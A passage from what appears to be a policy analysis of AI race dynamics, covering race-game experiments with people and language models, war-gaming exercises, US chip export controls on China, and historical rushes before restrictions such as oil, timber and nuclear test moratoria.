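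To match people's behaviour, Domingos and Han had to give players in the model only a very weak tendency to copy those who earn more, and have them switch strategy at random 5 percent of the time. With the fitted values, a player who sees someone else earning 50 units more copies them only about 62 percent of the time. A model this noisy predicts middling shares of unsafe choices for almost any game, so the match is not strong evidence that people were following these four strategies.

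The model also shows that, at 90 percent, the copier that starts safe does well against an always-unsafe rival because it stays half a step behind and loses. It keeps about 17 units with no risk, while two players who are always unsafe expect only 7 each. The loser faces no risk in this game, however many corners it has cut. A real developer in second place could still cause a catastrophe, and would not have the same incentive to stay second.

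### What this implies for a restriction

A restriction changes both the gap between two developers and what each sees the other doing. If a rule slows only the leader, the follower narrows the gap and sees a careful rival. If the experiment is a guide, both changes should make the follower more careful, at least while it is still working safely. This somewhat supports the models in which restraint spreads.

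If a country restricts its rival and keeps racing, the rival falls further behind and sees a reckless leader. In the regression, the leader's recklessness matters much more than the gap. It raises a careful player's chance of turning unsafe from 50 percent to about 65 percent, and also being a step behind raises it only to about 67 percent. A country that holds a rival back might therefore provoke less recklessness if it visibly took more care.

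A game with a £2 prize is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Players also fell behind only because they had chosen safe development more often than their rivals, and they could catch up at any time by choosing unsafe development. A company cut off from advanced chips may be unable to catch up, and it may react more angrily because a foreign government created the gap on purpose.

No published experiment appears to have compared a race that includes a moratorium or a sanction with the same race without one. Domingos and Han list coordinated slowdowns, monitoring and liability among the things to test next. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by randomly assigning pairs to a race with no rule, a race in which one player must be safe for several rounds, or a race in which both must. This would show whether the unrestricted player slows down, and whether players rush before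 the rule starts or after it ends.

### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Han and other researchers had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

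GPT-5.4-nano's result on this measure was close to people's, but it played differently. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of what a statistical model used to predict people's choices, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more strongly than people did. It made the unsafe choice almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

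Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether a small model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. This shows that a model can recite the rules and make plausible moves without following the game, though Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models, so its failure doesn't show that they were confused too.

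### Language models as developers, regulators and users

Two studies from 2025 include a regulator. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a developer, a regulator and a user. They ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and again with Mistral Large.

The developer earns 4 if the user adopts its product and loses 0.5 if it makes the product safe. If it cuts corners and the regulator enforces the rules, it loses 1.5. If the user always adopts, the developer should therefore comply when it expects enforcement more than one time in three. The regulator also earns 4 from adoption, loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing the rules, and gets a reward of varying size for catching an unsafe developer. The user gets 4 from a safe product and either 0.8 or −0.4 from an unsafe one.

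In some games the user could choose to adopt AI only if the regulator had a reputation for enforcing the rules. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, because the user doesn't adopt the product. This should encourage regulators to enforce the rules when enforcement is cheap.

Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. Without it, GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt AI, and those playing developers were divided between complying and cutting corners. With it, the GPT-4o agents became more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement cost the regulator more than it earned from adoption. Without conditional trust, Mistral Large agents mostly trusted, complied and enforced the rules. With it, those playing users refused to adopt AI, developers cut corners and regulators were lenient.

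The pattern changed again when the agents played ten rounds and could see earlier moves. GPT-4o developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first, then did so less and less. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent a personality, such as a strict regulator, distrust and non-compliance became the most common outcome in most of the conditional-trust games they tried, including many with GPT-4o.

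*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth agent that plays the media. This agent can give up some of its payoff to investigate either developers or regulators, and it gains or loses reputation depending on whether its recommendation to users is correct. The researchers again used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, this time for a single round.

When the media investigated developers, the developers mostly complied and the regulators never enforced the rules. The payoffs explain both results. A developer exposed as unsafe loses its customer and earns nothing, while a safe one earns 3.5, so an unsafe developer loses more from exposure than it would from the fine of 1.5. Since media scrutiny already deters unsafe development, a regulator can avoid the expense of enforcement. When the media investigated regulators instead, developers complied less. Regulators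 still mostly failed to enforce the rules, although the evolutionary version of the model predicted that scrutiny would make them do so.

The media agents investigated when a correct report brought a large enough gain in reputation. When correct reports brought no gain, a bigger penalty for wrong ones made them investigate more.

None of this is good evidence about how firms and states behave. Two models given the same payoffs reached opposite results, and a sentence about personality could change the outcome. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models mix the payoffs with what they learned in training about real regulators and companies. The instructions in the media study told each agent to output only its choice, so it could not write out its reasoning. Real companies have investors and employees who may object to a decision, and governments have voters, armies and long memories of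 past dealings.

The games also include only one developer at a time, so they can show a fine or a loss of customers deterring that developer, but not a rival speeding up. They would become more relevant if companies or governments let language models make such decisions for them, and then only for the models those companies or governments used.

### Role-playing games about AI races

Role-playing games lack experimental control but let players negotiate, lie, sign treaties and attack one another. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China.

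Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and the odds depend partly on earlier safety research.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as many students. At least 39 games had some participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

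Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification.

Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but teams under time pressure usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. Hurried agreements often led to cheating, and then to cyberattacks or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification. Players seldom prioritised audits of AI companies, even though American companies often hid what they were doing from their government.

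Being behind was dangerous in these games too, but in a different way from the experiment with volunteers. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it, often by trying to sabotage or steal its research. In a few, players used nuclear weapons. So a restriction that leaves a country far behind could increase the danger even if that country never cut corners on its own AI.

In some games, governments took strong early measures on AI safety and then turned to other goals, which suggests that a restriction may need someone to maintain it after the initial alarm has passed.

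These are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game, decided what happened in it and helped write the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and give no count of agreements or betrayals. The game was meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and many players already worried about them. None of the games took place in China, so the players on the Chinese team may have acted out a Western idea of how China would behave.

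The format probably encourages betrayal. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and the players know the game will end soon. A team that cheats on the last turn avoids the consequences a real government would face. The secret question about compliance may also prompt players to consider cheating. The games are better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often it would.

Late negotiations were also a problem in exercises run by RAND. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants needed international cooperation to manage a crisis but negotiated too slowly to get it in time. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. The researchers recommend setting up international arrangements that can start working quickly, and using public funding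 and purchasing to obtain more information from developers.

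## What chip export controls on China have done

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the largest real test of what happens when one country tries to slow another's AI industry. The controls don't limit how fast American developers can go, so they are evidence of how a rival reacts to pressure, but not of how it would react to a rule that applied to both countries.

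### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the controls. Its first rules required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, reports that officials justified the controls mainly by pointing to military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats them mainly as controls on advanced AI, applied through chips.

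Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS changed the performance thresholds to catch more of them. The same update covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 BIS added more equipment, many more Chinese companies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that keep an AI processor supplied with data. These steps were meant to stop China from making its own advanced AI chips.

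In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's stated aim as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China and that is useful mainly for running models, but it relented that summer.

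The policy loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, subject to a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now it would review them case by case. Defenders hope the sales will earn revenue and keep China dependent on American chips.

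By the end of May 2026, BIS was tightening its controls again. It confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That left a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000,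 so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule as well.

### The gap in compute

The controls have left Chinese companies with far less compute than American ones, and domestic chips have not come close to filling the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, about 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

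Memory is the main obstacle. Huawei's 2026 production divides by memory supply as follows.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The equipment controls also limit Huawei, because its manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's does.

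The difference also shows in data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and concluded that the computers could draw up to 286 megawatts. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were in the buildings. The working chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

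The 90 percent range for that figure runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Comparing single sites exaggerates the difference between the countries, since Chinese companies can spread their work over several sites and rent chips abroad. Colossus 2 has 14 times the capacity of Horinger, while Wang estimates a sevenfold gap between the United States and China as a whole.

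### The smaller gap in models

Chinese models lag by much less than the difference in compute would suggest. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, making up a sevenfold disadvantage in compute through algorithms alone would take about 22 months, but the measured lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. This comparison is crude, because a Chinese developer can put a larger share of its chips into one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage.

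According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese developers have relied on three American sources: smuggled Nvidia chips, rented ones and the outputs of American models. They use those outputs for distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If Gan is right that about 80 percent of a follower's progress comes from the leader, a chip shortage would slow Chinese developers much less than the size of the shortage implies.

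The lag has also not grown steadily since 2022, although steady growth might be expected if the controls had a larger effect each year. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The prediction about models was too bold, though Kimi K3 came close on some tests in 2026. The controls may have done little to slow Chinese model development, or they may have kept the lag where it was when Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up.

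Developers' schedules give more direct evidence that losing compute slows their work. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

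Both reports come from unnamed sources, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast about a complete cut-off. The delay at Z.AI is also partly due to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. They tightened those safeguards at about the same time as the government tightened the chip rules, so if Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from chips. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months by late November, up from between three and six, but that increase can't show the effect of a rule that was then ten days old.

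Some Asian data centre operators have already reacted by looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, the Business Times reports. They evidently expect to lose Chinese business. The newspaper also reports that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by about 7 percent between the end of October and late November, though rental prices also move for other reasons.

### Substitutes for American chips

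Chinese developers now use domestic chips in production. DeepSeek, for example, uses Huawei's Ascend chips to answer users' requests. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts the main online library of AI models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Demand in China is so strong that Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

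Huawei is nearly doubling its output in 2026, from a low base of 800,000 chips in 2025. A guaranteed home market surely helps. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. It also reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

The executive's claim was an exaggeration. Weak chips are better suited to running a model than to training one, because training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training with Western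 chips whenever they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but it costs more.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system closely links 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's latest chip delivers 3.4 times less computation per dollar than Nvidia's B300, though it may match the B300's memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some uses. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030, even if the company's plans succeed.

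Scarce compute also gives developers a reason to get more out of every chip. Z.AI responded to its delays by releasing GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with two to three trillion. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had shown at the turn of 2025 that a Chinese company could build strong models cheaply. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy.

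The clearest way the controls speed up AI development as a whole may be by encouraging methods for training models with less compute. A chip factory in China benefits mainly Chinese companies, but a published training method benefits every developer, including the American ones with the most chips. However, all developers want to cut costs, so it is hard to know which of these methods came earlier because of the controls.

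Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suits a developer that is short of chips, because customers run the model on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services now help Chinese models spread abroad. The chip controls don't stop a data centre in Europe, for example, from offering a Chinese model to European customers.

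### What would have happened anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. Its government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The 2019 round was about 50% larger than the first, so some increase in 2024 was likely even without the controls. The controls may have added to that increase, since the 2024 round was about as large as the first two combined.

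Even the years before 2022 don't show what China would have done without American pressure. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, a few months before the second round of the fund, and cut it off from its main foreign chip manufacturer in 2020. Anyone who treats 2019 to 2022 as the period without controls will therefore probably underestimate how much that pressure has added to China's efforts.

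The compute gap is hard to attribute to the controls for a similar reason. American companies earn more from AI and would have built larger data centres even if Nvidia had sold freely to China. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's technical lag to the controls, which is reasonable for its manufacturing, but no one knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought from Nvidia. The controls have also been inconsistent and leaky, so the record since 2022 mostly shows the effects of imperfect controls. On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia.

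In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers before and after export controls hit their Chinese customers. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't cover. Their shares underperformed, losing about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for the lost business with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

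That study covers controls on particular Chinese companies, and many of those controls predate the 2022 chip rules. A fall in share prices measures the losses investors expect. The study is good evidence that controls cost the country that imposes them, and that they can lead companies to cut more business ties than the law requires. It can't show whether China's chip companies became more inventive.

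Comparing Chinese firms' research spending, patents or sales before and after the October 2022 export controls would not show what effect the controls had. The firms that lost access to American technology often also received new subsidies and gained customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia. If their research spending rose, any of these changes could be the reason. A better study would compare companies that received similar subsidies but depended to different degrees on American parts. It would also measure the quality of patents as well as their number, since companies can file more patents merely to qualify for state support.

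### Tighter controls or looser ones

Supporters of tighter controls rely mainly on the figures for compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, by which three million H200s would provide more than three times Huawei's output for the year. CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's current output.

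The supporters' best evidence is perhaps that Chinese developers smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them through intermediaries in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if Ascend chips were an adequate replacement. According to the Hoover Institution article, access to compute also helps attract Chinese AI researchers to the United States, so China may lose talent because of the shortage.

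Critics respond that a lead of a few months is too small a gain for four years of controls. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter rules would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent. The Cairo Review also cites the cost to Western chip companies, which it estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China's retaliatory limits on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

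Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the United States' lead in compute under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The stricter one would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows American compute in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

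| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with managed access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap, but critics argue that strict enforcement causes the growth. If China's production grows quickly only under strict enforcement, the right comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells of the table, which both show a fivefold gap. Washington would then gain nothing from strict enforcement by 2030, and China would have a chip industry that the United States could no longer cut off.

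Strict enforcement would still gain time in the years before then. Rhodium Group projects that it would double the gap to twelve times in 2027, compared with seven times under the looser policy. Whether this is worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later depends on when the dangerous period comes. Rhodium Group describes the same disagreement among Americans. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a short lead will be decisive, which would make the gap in 2027 matter far more than the gap in 2030. Huang and his allies expect ordinary progress over many years.

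The strongest version of the critics' argument also depends on China easing its push for self-reliance in chips if the controls loosen, which seems doubtful. Chinese officials have pressed companies to buy domestic chips even when American ones were available, and after losing access once, the government has good reason not to depend on American chips again. Looser controls would probably slow the growth of Chinese production somewhat by taking customers from Huawei, but they are unlikely to end that push.

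### Effects on safety and negotiation

Slower Chinese development delays whatever risk Chinese systems would create and gives American developers time that they may or may not use to work on safety, but it does not by itself make AI safer. Supporters of the controls such as Anthropic argue, in Rhodium Group's summary, that the United States can limit its own speed only if China slows down too. This argument is coherent, but it supports the controls only if American developers then do slow down.

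There is little evidence on whether the controls have made Chinese developers more careless. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese models were released without the guardrails against biological, chemical and similar dangers that companies such as Anthropic prioritise, but it doesn't show that a chip shortage was the reason. A shortage could contribute by making it harder for a developer to do both another training run and a month of safety tests. In the University of Chicago model, taking resources from a small number of competitors can make the race more dangerous. But a developer might also skip safety tests because it is short of cash or eager to please its government.

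The spread of open-weight models is a more concrete worry. Developers can't withdraw these models after finding a fault, and users can remove the safeguards. To the extent that the controls encourage Chinese companies to publish their models instead of serving them from their own data centres, any slowdown at the frontier comes with less control over slightly less advanced models.

The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, because none can work without China. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not, if it believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. That would be far worse than a faster race, but the essay gives no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

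China has continued to take part in talks on AI safety despite the controls. It signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened the rules, and presented its own AI safety institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule. The rule on remote access came out days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and one that discusses safety might still refuse inspections by a country that is trying to limit its compute.

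The controls also allow the United States to offer China access to chips in return for verified limits on how developers use them. That offer loses value as Huawei's production grows. Smuggling and renting through intermediaries make it harder for inspectors to establish who has how much compute, which they would need to do before either side could trust an agreement.

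## Rushing before a restriction starts and catching up after it ends

The chip controls show how a rival adapts while a restriction is in force, but developers can also respond before one starts. Once a government announces that something will become illegal or expensive, anyone who planned to do it later has a reason to do it now. If the restriction is temporary, developers can prepare for its end while it is in force.

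### The green paradox

Economists have studied early rushes most closely in fossil fuels, where Hans-Werner Sinn named the effect the "green paradox". Suppose the owner of an oilfield has 100 barrels to sell over two decades. Demand is the same in both, so (ignoring interest) the best plan is to sell 50 barrels in each. Then the government announces that nobody may sell more than 30 barrels in the second decade. The owner now sells 70 in the first, at a lower price to attract enough buyers. The law was meant to reduce oil use, but it increases use in the first decade and leaves the total unchanged.

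Total use stays the same only if the owner eventually sells every barrel. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) assumes instead that extraction costs rise as producers use up the easiest deposits, so some of the expensive fuel stays in the ground. A future carbon tax still increases use before it starts, but it can reduce total use, so a rush beforehand doesn't prove that a restriction has failed.

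*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) illustrates how large the effect could be in theory. In its calculation, with an interest rate of 3 percent and a realistic response of demand to price, oil use would take until 2110 to fall by 83 percent without any law. If a worldwide law required the same fall by 2050, oil use would rise by about a fifth as soon as people expected the law. The calculation leaves out new oil discoveries and growing demand.

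### Tests with oil and coal

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. It passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. While Congress debated it, people bet on its chances in a prediction market. Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in those odds with the price of oil futures, which are contracts for later delivery. When the bill looked more likely to pass, oil prices fell, and prices for more distant delivery dates fell further. Oil in storage also declined. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil use by 2 percent, and that the debate alone raised consumption by about one day's worth of world demand.

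The link between oil prices and the climate bill's odds of passing was stronger on days when the odds moved a lot, usually because of committee meetings scheduled well in advance. This makes it less likely that the link arose because cheap oil made the bill easier to pass.

Lemoine used a single event. In April 2010 Senator Lindsey Graham unexpectedly abandoned the Senate's version of the bill over a weekend, and coal futures then rose by $1.30 a ton. In the published version, *Green expectations*, Lemoine attributes the rise mainly to coal storage and estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before the bill collapsed. That is about 0.2 percent of a year's American emissions. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding the same week, which makes the effect of Graham's decision hard to isolate.

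The American Acid Rain Program gives better evidence of what people burned. It became law in November 1990, and its limits on sulphur dioxide began in January 1995 for 263 of the dirtiest generating units. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, compared power plants that faced the 1995 limits with other plants in the same states, 288 in all. Coal prices fell by about 9 percent after the announcement, as the theory predicts. Yet the affected plants as a group didn't buy more coal, and the coal they bought on the open market became cleaner.

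Long-term coal contracts seem to explain much of this. They lasted about ten years on average, so most plants couldn't take full advantage of the lower price. Plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the open market did increase their purchases, by about 14 to 17 percent relative to other affected plants. Electricity is also hard to store, so a plant can't burn extra coal in 1993 to generate the power its customers will need in 1996.

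### Cutting the trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Landowners in North Carolina had more freedom to act early. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, and the Endangered Species Act forbids owners to damage its habitat. Under guidelines issued in 1985, a single colony could cost an owner up to $200,000 in lost timber. But an owner could legally cut down the pines before they attracted any birds.

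Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the chance of harvest was 44.1 percent with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with many colonies nearby. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. That could mean all of them cut slightly early, or one in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. Lueck and Michael roughly estimate that the early cutting destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies.

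The rush then seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, surveyed 530 landowners about the years 1993 to 1997 and found little early cutting. By then the government was enforcing the rules more flexibly. From 1995 it also offered "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which an owner who protected the existing birds would face no further restrictions if more arrived. This suggests that a less threatening rule can remove the reason to rush. However, the survey had less information on timber value, so it may have missed some early cutting.

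A specific warning can still set off a rush. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, who cut down mature pines after officials announced they were mapping woodpecker habitat. In 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much land in a few months as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

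### Nuclear tests before and after a moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 to September 1961, without a treaty or inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists the number of tests each year.

| Year | All countries | Soviet Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
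| 1956 | 33 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 1957 | 55 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 1958 | 116 | 34 | 77 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 71 | 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 1962 | 178 | 79 | 96 | 2 |
| 1963 | 50 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 60 | 9 | 45 | 2 |

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing from 31 October, and the United States then carried out 37 of its 77 tests for the year in the seven weeks before that date. Many were small, but it is hard to see why they had to happen that autumn except for the deadline. This timing is better evidence of a rush than the yearly total, because testing was already growing quickly.

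The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 and carried out 59 nuclear tests in the last four months of the year, more than in 1957 and 1958 combined. No country could organise that many tests so quickly without advance preparation, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, carrying out 10 tests that year and 96 the next.

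The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 had no comparable rush just before it. The Soviet Union didn't test at all that year. Negotiators agreed on the text within two weeks in July, which left little time to hurry. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so countries could continue testing there, and they did. About three quarters of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests since 1945 were underground.

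### Stockpiling chips and machines

Chips and chipmaking machines are easy to stockpile before a restriction starts. The clearest figures come from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would require export licences for more of these machines. The requirement began on 1 September, but ASML could still ship some of the machines under licence until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography imports in December, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

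Not all of this was a rush. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could deliver because other customers had postponed theirs. China's share also stayed close to half for the first three quarters of 2024, after the new licence rule had taken effect, although buyers may have feared further controls. China's imports of all chipmaking equipment grew by only about 14 percent in 2023. The December figure therefore probably reflects companies moving deliveries into the last permitted weeks more than a huge increase in total purchases.

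In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20 chips to China, with immediate effect. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, but it then took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips and components that it could no longer sell to China. Because the government gave no notice, Nvidia could not rush this remaining stock to buyers before the restriction applied.

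Stockpiling chips before a control begins mostly weakens its deterrent effect, because the company can carry on after the control begins, as Huawei has done with its stock of foreign memory. Buying early doesn't by itself speed up AI development. A company that stores the extra chips may train no faster than before, and it has less money for other things.

### Europe's deadline for new models

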